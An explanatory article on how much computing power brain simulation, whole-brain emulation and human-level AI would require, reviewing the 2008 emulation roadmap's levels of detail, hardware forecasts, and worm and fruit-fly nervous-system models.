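# Simulating a brain and matching its abilities: how the purpose changes the computing power required

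## What is being asked when someone asks how much computing a brain needs

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, and since at least the 1990s researchers have tried to work out how powerful a computer would have to be to do what those cells do. Published estimates range from about 10^12 to about 10^43 operations per second. Some of that spread comes from ignorance about the brain, and much of the rest comes from differences in what researchers want to do. Some want to explain how a piece of brain tissue produces its electrical activity, or to help a surgeon plan an operation. Others want to copy a particular person's brain into software, or to build a machine that does intellectual work as well as a person does. These aims require different models, and the choice of model largely determines the estimate.

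### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a main body, branching extensions (dendrites) that take in signals from other neurons, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. The far end of the axon branches and meets other cells at junctions called synapses. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) cites a count of 86.1 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8.1 billion, and about as many cells of other kinds. Nobody has counted the synapses one by one, but estimates usually assume 10^14 to 10^15, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 for each neuron.

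Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane maintain different concentrations of ions (charged atoms) on its two sides, which produces a voltage across it. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they open. If the voltage reaches a threshold, voltage-sensitive channels open, ions rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals. These chemicals cross a narrow gap and open channels in the next neuron, raising or lowering its voltage. Modellers often represent the expected size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes over time with the activity of the neurons on either side of the synapse.

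A lot happens in a brain beyond this basic account. Some chemicals diffuse widely and alter whole groups of neurons, some neurons exchange current directly through electrical junctions, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that help maintain the brain, may also take part in processing. Neuroscientists have not settled how much of this a model can leave out, and the answer may well depend on the model's purpose.

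### FLOP/s, memory and data transfer

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) performed per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The unit is useful even if nothing in a brain resembles a FLOP because, as Carlsmith explains, an estimate in FLOP/s assumes only that enough of these operations could accomplish the tasks that the brain accomplishes.

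Two current machines give a sense of scale. One Rubin chip, an AI processor from NVIDIA, performs up to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, performs 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, which are more precise. It ranks first on the November 2026 list of TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, and is one of five machines on the list that reach exascale, or 10^18 FLOP/s.

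The chip's figure is a theoretical peak, which NVIDIA still marked as preliminary in a June 2026 datasheet. It also depends on precision. The same chip performs 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 5 × 10^16 in 4-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros, a range of about 1,500 to one. Programs that solve physical equations often need high precision, whereas trained AI systems can often run at low precision. So an AI engineer may need a quarter of a chip to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, while somebody modelling ion channels may need thirty chips.

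A machine often reaches some other limit, such as memory, before it runs out of arithmetic speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a simplified model of a whole mouse brain needs around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Rubin chip's rated speed at 16 bits is forty times what the model needs, but the chip holds only 288 gigabytes. Storing the model would therefore take four to seven chips, which would have to transmit every spike that crosses from one chip to another.

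The speed of moving data is a separate limit. The Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, or 9.6 × 10^12 numbers of 16 bits each. To reach its peak speed, it must perform about 400 operations on every number it fetches. A simple synapse is close to the worst case, because the program fetches a weight and adds it only once. Supercomputers have the same limit. LineShine set its record on a benchmark that suits fast arithmetic. On HPCG, which reflects data-intensive work according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reaches 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one per cent of its record speed.

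Carlsmith's estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warns that they don't show which actual computers would be sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains.

### Four purposes, four tests

The question of how much computing a model needs has no definite answer without a success criterion, a statement of what the model must reproduce to be good enough for its purpose.

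Many neuroscientists use simulations to explain a phenomenon. Their model succeeds if it reproduces the phenomenon by the mechanism they propose, and still matches real tissue when they alter that mechanism. Clinicians have a narrower aim, which is to test treatments cheaply before trying them on patients. A medical model succeeds if its predictions are accurate enough to improve a decision about treatment, even if it is badly wrong about memory or language.

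Copying a brain is a far more demanding goal than matching its abilities. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning one particular brain and building software from the scan. The copy succeeds if it behaves "in essentially the same way as the original brain". An emulation, in their sense, produces this behaviour by reproducing the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. A simulation needs to reproduce only some chosen properties. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

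The last purpose is building AI. A system succeeds if it performs the cognitive tasks a human brain can, and does so as well as the brain does. Carlsmith treats a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. The system's inner workings don't matter, so it doesn't need neurons, real or simulated.

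Sandberg and Bostrom use ordinary computers to show that the detail a simulation needs depends on what it must reproduce. A simulation of an old machine can leave out most of what the operating system did if only the result of a calculation matters, but it may have to model the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect.

### The arithmetic behind most estimates

Most estimates that start from the brain's components multiply three numbers:

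FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per update × updates per second

A part is the smallest thing the model represents, such as a brain region, a neuron, a piece of a neuron or a molecule. The size of the parts is the model's level of detail. The program advances the model in small time steps and recalculates the state of the parts at each step. Steps have to be short compared with the fastest process in the model, and smaller parts tend to involve faster processes, so a more detailed model usually needs both more parts and more steps.

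In an invented network of 1,000 neurons, each neuron has 1,000 incoming synapses and fires five times a second. One team wants to know whether the network can tell two patterns of input apart. They try spiking point neurons, which are model neurons without any shape that add up their inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. Ten operations per neuron every millisecond are enough, plus one addition at a synapse each time a spike arrives there.

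A second team wants to know how a drug that blocks one type of ion channel would change the firing. A point neuron has no channels to block, so they use a compartment model, which divides each neuron into many pieces with their own voltages and ion channels. The model might have 100 pieces per neuron and need 500 operations per piece at each step of one fortieth of a millisecond. Its synapses carry currents that rise and fade, so the synapses also need updating at every step, at ten operations each.

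| Model | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern question: neurons | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^7 |
| Pattern question: synapses | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 × 10^6 |
| Drug question: pieces of neuron | 100,000 | 500 | 40,000 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Drug question: synapses | 1,000,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 4 × 10^11 |

For the same 1,000 neurons, the first team needs 1.5 × 10^7 FLOP/s and the second needs 2.4 × 10^12, or 160,000 times as much. For the neurons themselves, the finer division multiplies the computation by 100, the more complex equations by 50 and the shorter steps by 40. For 86 billion neurons, the totals would be about 10^15 and 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, even if the two teams agreed on every fact of neuroscience.

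The example exaggerates a little for clarity, since the second team's neurons are very detailed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron requires 0.3 million FLOP/s when modelled as a point and 4 million when modelled with five compartments, about 13 times as much. Memory only doubles, from 15 to 30 kilobytes.

### What multiplies the total

These figures are the computing power needed to run a finished model once in real time, but hardly anyone runs a model only once. The drug team will want to try, say, 20 doses, with 50 random starting states for each dose and ten simulated seconds per run. That makes 10,000 simulated seconds and takes 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which is a total number of operations rather than a rate.

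Before any of those runs, the team has to fit the model. Nobody will have measured the density of every channel in every piece of every neuron, so the team searches for values that make the model reproduce recordings from real cells. If the search takes 10,000 trial runs of the same length, it needs ten times as much computing as the experiment itself. A medical model tailored to individuals may need a new search for each patient.

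In AI, the corresponding computation is training, in which a machine-learning system acquires its abilities from data. Running compute is the number of operations needed to operate the finished system, and training compute is the number used to produce it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. Training therefore took about a billion times as much compute as classifying one picture, so a network that goes on to classify a billion pictures will have used about as much compute for running as for training. If the pattern team's network has to learn its task, it will also need training compute, but on a smaller scale.

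A copied brain would in principle need no training, because the scan is supposed to supply what the original brain had already learned. The model may still need fitting, since Zanichelli and colleagues note that a map of the brain's structure, without recordings of its activity, leaves many of a model's values undetermined.

The purpose also determines how fast the model must run. A model that controls a robot or holds a conversation has to run in real time, so its computer must deliver the full figure in FLOP/s. Someone who wanted to watch ten years of brain development in a month would need about 120 times as much. Anyone who can wait can use a slower machine, as long as the model fits in its memory. The drug team's 1,000 runs take a little under three hours on a machine that sustains 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a little over a day on one a tenth as fast, with the same results. Sandberg and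 Bostrom count even a copy of a brain as successful if it runs at a different speed from the original.

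## The 2008 roadmap for copying a whole brain in software

The highest published estimate, 10^43 operations per second, comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for copying a brain. It is one row of a table that lists the computing power an emulation would need at different levels of detail, and they did not offer it as their answer. Which row applies depends on facts about brains that nobody had established in 2008 or has since. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007, to which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University had invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology.

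### What an emulation shares with the original

Sandberg and Bostrom make their distinction between simulation and emulation exact in a footnote. A system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also takes in the input I, and a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, all within some tolerance. It is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f once every state of one system has been paired with a state of the other. An emulation must therefore match the first system's inner workings, while a simulation can get them wrong and still produce the right outputs through a convenient choice of G.

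Taken literally, this definition rules out copying a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and no scan will capture a starting state perfectly. The roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard. Brains work despite their own noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have carried on. The copy's behaviour has to stay within the range expected from the original under the same noise, but it can make different choices.

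The roadmap's most attractive hypothesis is that people can copy a brain without understanding the whole of it. They need a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules for how the parts change from moment to moment. In the roadmap's example, suppose that synchronised oscillations bind separate features into one concept. A correct model of the neurons and their connections will then oscillate in the same way, even if its builders know nothing about binding.

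Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders need some understanding of the brain. They have to know which features of the tissue matter before deciding what to scan, and testing the copy requires some knowledge of what a working brain does on a large scale. The understanding required depends on the level of detail in the simulation. Scientists understand the mechanics of molecules well and the biophysics of membranes less well, and nobody can write down the rule by which a whole brain area turns its inputs into outputs. But the computing power required rises steeply as the simulated parts get smaller. A team that understands little can in principle make up for it by using more computing power to simulate the brain in finer detail.

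### Success criteria, from parts list to person

The roadmap distinguishes nine achievements.

| | Achievement | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects on one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that the objects in this brain have entries |
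| 3 | Functional emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular role, such as a human job |
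| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The original person continues as the copy |

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on the first five levels and leave the sixth aside as poorly understood and hard to test. Their fifth criterion requires the copy to keep most of the original's memories and skills, and its activity to be more like the original's than like any other brain's. The second requirement is easier to meet, because a rough copy of a woman's brain might resemble hers more than anyone else's and still have lost half her memories. As a practical test for animals, they propose training the animal before scanning it and checking whether the copy still gives the trained responses.

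The table of computing demands comes about seventy pages later and has no column for any of these criteria. Readers have to judge for themselves which criteria a given amount of computing would be enough to meet, and that judgement depends on scale separation.

### Scale separation

When a system has scale separation, researchers can predict its large-scale behaviour without modelling its smallest parts. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which countless atoms interact with an oscillating field. Equations for the growth and decay of whole patterns of light predict the laser's behaviour accurately without including individual atoms. Similarly, an emulator can copy a computer's ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack this separation. Their small motions keep affecting the large ones, so predicting the overall flow requires modelling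 everything down to the microscale.

Nobody knows at which scale, if any, a brain behaves like the laser. The roadmap cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence a decision about a sensation, so very small disturbances sometimes affect behaviour. This is a much bigger problem for models that average neurons into groups than for a model that includes every neuron, which could represent the same disturbance.

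The roadmap considers several places where a cut-off might lie. A simple rule for signals and synaptic strengths might replace the detailed chemistry of the synapse, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. The authors think a cut-off at the level of minicolumns, small groups of neurons in the cortex, is less likely. One at the level of atoms seems likely but would require enormous computing power. The authors accept that emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off, because influences from below the modelled scale would keep altering the brain in ways the model could not capture.

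Each row of the computing table therefore gives the computing power an emulation would need if the cut-off lies at that level. To find the cut-off, Sandberg and Bostrom propose modelling the same small piece of tissue at several levels of detail. Researchers would use the most detailed model as the reference and simplify the others until the results changed noticeably. The findings would hold only for that piece of tissue, because simplifications that work for the retina might not work for the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

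### The eleven levels and their computing demands

John Fiala, a workshop participant, introduced the eleven-level scale that the roadmap adapts. The table below gives Sandberg and Bostrom's own factors and totals for one human brain running in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Parts | FLOP per part | Steps per second | Printed FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing | 100–1,000? | ? | ? | ? |
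| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 10^7 | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and synapses | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrophysiology: ion channels and voltages in pieces of neurons | 10^15, with 10 variables each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Metabolome: also concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
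| 7 | Proteome: also proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | about 10^26 atoms | ? | 10^13–10^20 | ? |

The single-molecule row requires 10^21 times as much computing power as the electrophysiology row. It has 10^10 times as many parts, and its time steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second multiply the requirement by another 10^11.

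Not all the printed totals equal the product of their factors. In the population row, 10^13 connections at one operation each and 100 steps per second give the printed 10^15 FLOP/s. In the spiking row, 10^15 connections at ten operations each and 1,000 steps per second give 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed total. The printed total would be correct if each connection needed one operation per step.

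The spiking row assumes that the program updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. Nearly all the computation goes into these updates, because updating 10^11 neurons at the same rate takes only 10^15 FLOP/s. The roadmap also reproduces a formula from Brette and colleagues in which the program does work at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If each neuron fires once a second and has 10,000 synapses that need one operation per spike, the synapses also take 10^15 FLOP/s. The total is then 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 5,000 times less than the row's own factors give. This shortcut works only if the program can wait until a spike arrives to calculate what happened at the synapse since the last one.

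The electrophysiology row is ambiguous. It lists 10^3 operations "per ms per compartment", where a compartment is a piece of a neuron. Taken literally, this gives 10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^3 milliseconds per second = 10^21 FLOP/s. The printed total of 10^22 is right if each compartment needs 10^3 operations per time step, since there are ten steps per millisecond. If each of a compartment's ten variables needs 10^3 operations per step, as in the rows below, the total is 10^23.

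The literal reading fits the rest of the roadmap best. The roadmap's comparison of neuron models lists the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a 1952 description of how ion channels produce a spike, at 1,200 operations per millisecond. The estimate in an appendix, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is the same 1,200 multiplied by 10^15 compartments, apparently without converting milliseconds into seconds. With the conversion, the result is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

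A simulation cited in the roadmap allows a rough check. In 2006 Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a network of 22 million neurons, with six compartments each and 11 billion synapses in total, on an IBM supercomputer. They used a nominal 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and each simulated second took 5,942 seconds, which is about six million operations per synapse per simulated second. At the same rate, a human brain with 10^15 synapses would need 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The machine's nominal speed overstates the work it does, while six compartments per neuron is a coarse division, so the agreement with the row is only limited evidence for the row's figure.

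Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" and point out that a tenfold error moves their forecast dates by only about five years. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it doesn't justify quoting 10^18 FLOP/s as the requirement for a spiking model, because the factors in that row don't support the figure. The totals also leave out the simulated body and its surroundings, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would need very roughly 10^14 FLOP/s for the body and several times that for the surroundings. These amounts are negligible compared with the total in the spiking row, but not compared with the total in the population row.

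### The workshop poll

The roadmap's only direct guide to which row applies is an informal poll of workshop participants, whose consensus "appeared to be" levels 4 to 6. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, matches these levels to the printed figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, which span a factor of ten million. Two participants had more hope for high-level models, and two others thought a copy might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first.

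The poll is better evidence about its participants than about brains. Sandberg and Bostrom name thirteen participants, including Ralph Merkle, Robin Hanson and Eugene Leitl, who had all written about emulation in the 1980s or 1990s, and Randal Koene, who had proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. A neuroscientist who thinks that no practical level of detail would be enough is unlikely to spend two days planning the project, so the poll probably missed most people who hold that view. The roadmap also omits the wording of the question and the number of votes for each level.

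### Copying an individual, and copying for the first time

Some participants linked the level of detail to the success criterion. Fiala thought a copy would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to include everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and the randomness of synapses contribute. Others put the minimum for individuality at level 5.

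Copying a particular person's brain should take more computing power than simulating a generic human one. Billions of people with different synapses all learn to walk and talk, so a vast number of settings would work for a generic brain. The large models of 2008 usually drew the properties of their neurons at random from a preset distribution. A copy of one person can't be made that way, because forming a long-term memory requires changes in particular synapses, and the copy needs that person's values for them. A population model averages over groups of neurons and loses those values. If the chemical state of a synapse also affects how it will change in future, a lasting copy may need the chemistry of each synapse too.

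Whether the spinal cord must also be copied depends on what the copy is for. The spinal cord learns, so a copy of the brain alone would lose some of its owner's control over the body. Sandberg and Bostrom think a generic spinal cord might be an adequate replacement, although the simulated body could be nearly paralysed for months while the brain and the cord adapted to each other. This might be acceptable in a copy meant to preserve a person, since people who injure their spinal cords remain the same people, but it would be a serious defect in a copy that had to start work right away.

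What the copy must include also depends on how long it has to last. New neurons take more than a week to form, so a copy that must be faithful for only a few days could leave them out. It would still need to simulate changes in synapses to form new long-term memories.

Early copies may need more detail than later ones because their builders won't yet know what they can safely omit. Later teams could remove details from a working copy one at a time. Eugene Izhikevich made a similar simplification for single neurons, deriving a model with two variables from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. It takes 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200 and, by his count, can reproduce 21 features of real neurons' firing, against 19 for the original equations. But he needed the full equations, and a mathematical analysis of them, to do this. The two participants who wanted elements of levels 8 and 9 expected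 mature emulations to run mostly at levels 4 and 5, which would reduce the computing power required, as given in the printed table, from at least 10^27 FLOP/s to 10^22 or less.

### Koene's objection

Koene later told MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that the document was not really a roadmap, and that those involved largely agreed. In his view, it contained no concrete plan for achieving emulation. It dealt almost entirely with how to acquire the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its input and output signals.

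Koene's example is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus. Berger fitted mathematical functions that turn the signals entering a piece of tissue into the signals that leave it, so that a device could do the tissue's job. This method requires deciding which signals matter, and Koene argues that this depends on what would count as a satisfactory emulation. A computer chip gives off heat as well as ones and zeros, but someone who wants to reproduce its calculations has no reason to copy the heat. So he thinks researchers should settle what an emulation has to achieve before asking what level of detail it needs.

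The objection is partly unfair. Sandberg and Bostrom do set out success criteria, and they describe estimating a model's parameter values from images as the hardest and least understood problem in interpreting a scan. But their computing table leaves out the computing needed to fit those values.

Koene also told MIRI that an emulation would mix levels, though he called this "strictly a hunch!" The timing and patterns of spikes might often be enough, with more detail needed in certain places or at certain times. Such a mixture could take much more computing power than the lower level alone. Level 4 takes 10^19 FLOP/s for a whole brain, at the corrected rate, and level 5 takes 10^22. If one per cent of a brain needed level 5 and the rest needed only level 4, that one per cent would take 10^20 FLOP/s, about ten times as much as the rest.

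### The forecast dates and the machines that arrived

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power. They used two trends, in which the power that a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level | Printed FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
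|---|---|---|---|
| 3, populations | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4, spiking network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

The supercomputer dates actually fit a budget of 100 million dollars, the approximate price of Roadrunner, which was the fastest machine of 2008 and performed about 10^15 FLOP/s. By the roadmap's formula, a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s only in about 2026. According to the roadmap, a project with a billion dollars could subtract 11.1 years from these dates. For the spiking network, that gives 2008, the year the roadmap was published. But a billion dollars would have bought only about 10^16 FLOP/s that year, a hundredth of the 10^18 listed for the spiking network.

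Supercomputers have since fallen well short of the roadmap's forecast. Carlsmith cites Fugaku, a Japanese machine that performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about a billion dollars, including the development of its technology. The roadmap's formula predicts about 45 times that speed for the same money in the same year. LineShine, the record holder in 2026, performs 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Growth from Roadrunner at the forecast rate would have reached that speed in about 2020. LineShine is fast enough for the figure printed in the spiking row, but not for the 10^19 FLOP/s that results from multiplying the row's factors.

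AI chips look much better. Carlsmith's other example is NVIDIA's V100, which delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about 10,000 dollars. A million dollars' worth would deliver 10^16 FLOP/s, about 40 times the roadmap's forecast for ordinary computers in 2020 and a little over half its forecast for supercomputers. This comparison overstates the chips' advantage, because their rating is for low-precision arithmetic and the price excludes the rest of the machine. Low precision may be enough for parts of an emulation. The roadmap argues that the brain's own noise limits how precise a copy has to be, and it allots only one byte to each variable at level 5. But storing a voltage in one byte is easier than solving the equations for it at that precision.

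Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be a smaller problem than processing speed. With current chips, memory is the larger problem for the model in the spiking row. That model needs 8,000 terabytes, or eight bytes for each connection, which would fill about 28,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, while 2,500 of those chips would be enough to supply 10^19 FLOP/s at their rated 16-bit speed. At level 5, processing speed is still the larger problem, because about 35,000 chips could store the model but reaching 10^22 FLOP/s would take 2.5 million.

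Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario combined a level of detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a path for computing power that eventually levelled off, and guesses about progress in scanning and neuroscience. In the scenarios where emulation was achieved, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

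Those shares depend heavily on which data about past computers he extrapolated from. With a different data set, neuroscience was the last to be ready in 51 per cent of scenarios and computing power in 32 per cent. The share of scenarios in which computers never became powerful enough rose from 20 to 51 per cent. Sandberg says that the results largely combine his own guesses. All the scenarios assume that scale separation exists at some level, and he centred the random draw of that level on detailed electrophysiology because the workshop's participants had favoured it seven years earlier.

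## Worm and fruit fly: testing how much detail a copy needs

The 2008 roadmap lists the computing power that each level of detail would require, but only experiments can show which level is enough. Worms and flies are good subjects for these experiments because simulating their nervous systems, even in fairly fine detail, takes little computing power. If a model worm doesn't behave like a worm, its builders must lack data about the animal or have left out something that matters, because they have enough computing power.

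### The cost of running small and large brains

The table below shows Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates for a single mouse neuron multiplied by the approximate number of neurons in each of four animals.

| Animal | Neurons | FLOP/s, point neurons | FLOP/s, five compartments | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 9 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 5–9 megabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 4 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^11 | 2–4 gigabytes |
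| Mouse | 70 million | 2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 | 1–2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^17 | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |

This calculation is crude because a fly neuron has about 400 synapses on average and a human one has thousands, so the table probably overstates the fly's needs and understates the human's. Even so, one Rubin chip has over 60 times the memory the fly model needs and thousands of times the arithmetic speed. The human model with point neurons would need about seven chips for the arithmetic, at their rated speed, but about 4,500 to store the model.

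The fly's energy supply also indicates how little arithmetic its brain might need. From the brain's oxygen consumption, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that it can use about 5.1 × 10^12 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second. A spike uses roughly 9 million of these molecules, by an estimate for the related blowfly, so the brain's 140,000 neurons can't average more than about four spikes per second each. If each of the brain's 50 million synapses needs one addition per spike, together they require at most 2 × 10^8 operations per second.

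Mapping a brain produces far more data than simulating it requires. Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), while a running model of that brain needs one or two terabytes.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 White and colleagues published its connectome after a 15-year project that relied on tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. They combined sections from five animals and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which pass current directly between cells. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms. Yet nobody has built a model that behaves like the animal across a wide range of situations. A real worm searches for food, follows chemical and temperature gradients, sleeps,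 and learns which smells go with food or harm.

OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, models the worm down to its ion channels. Electrical recordings exist for only a small subset of those channels, so the project infers many values from similar channels in other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the neurons drive the body without receiving sensory feedback from it.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does have this feedback. It represents 136 of the neurons as compartment models with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The model worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and derived the settings of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the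 network reproduced the patterns of activity recorded in real worms. Matching those recordings is therefore weak evidence that the model's synapses resemble the worm's, because many other settings might have matched them as well.

Another worm model, modWorm, includes the complete connectome. According to *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, it reproduces forward and backward crawling in response to an external force or stimulation of the relevant neurons. Crawling is still a small part of what the worm does.

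A consumer computer can run any of these models, so computing power doesn't explain these limits. A more likely explanation is that the connectome leaves out much of how the worm's neurons communicate. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has genes for over 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

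A model could skip the biology and learn the patterns of activity directly, but this too would require far more data. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The rate at which errors fell with more data implies that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

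### A fly brain with one free parameter

An adult fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and most of what researchers know about how the fly's neurons connect comes from the past few years. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues tested how much of the fly's behaviour they could predict from wiring alone. They built a network of 127,400 spiking point neurons from the connectome of one female fly's brain.

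Each model neuron has a single voltage, which drifts back to −52 millivolts when no signals arrive. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, the spike starts to raise or lower the voltage of every neuron that the firing neuron connects to. The effect is larger when more synapses link the two neurons, and its direction depends on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases. Shiu and colleagues took almost all the model's settings from earlier studies. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, which they kept the same throughout the brain.

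Their main test was feeding. A hungry fly extends its proboscis, a long mouthpart, when it tastes sugar. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the measured wiring.

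Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 types also lifted it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always guessing "no" would have been right about 92. A more informative result is that the model correctly predicted 10 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with only one false positive.

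Across all the experiments, the model made 164 predictions, of which 91 per cent were correct. Nearly two thirds of the 164 came from the 106-type screen, in which most answers were "no". Without that screen, the figure is 84 per cent, which is a better guide to how well the model predicts feeding and grooming.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that activating a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would stop a fly from extending its proboscis to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, and live flies behaved that way. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron that helps trigger grooming. Only JO-CE strongly activated that neuron in the simulation, and recordings from flies confirmed the difference. One might have expected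 both groups to activate it, since JO-CE makes 103 synapses with it and JO-F makes 78.

The model's errors help show which details matter. In live flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits the feeding pathway, so the team suspects that it works by lifting that inhibition. All neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. The model contains no neuropeptides, and when the team suppressed, only in Usnea, a gene that neurons need to process them, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing Usnea.

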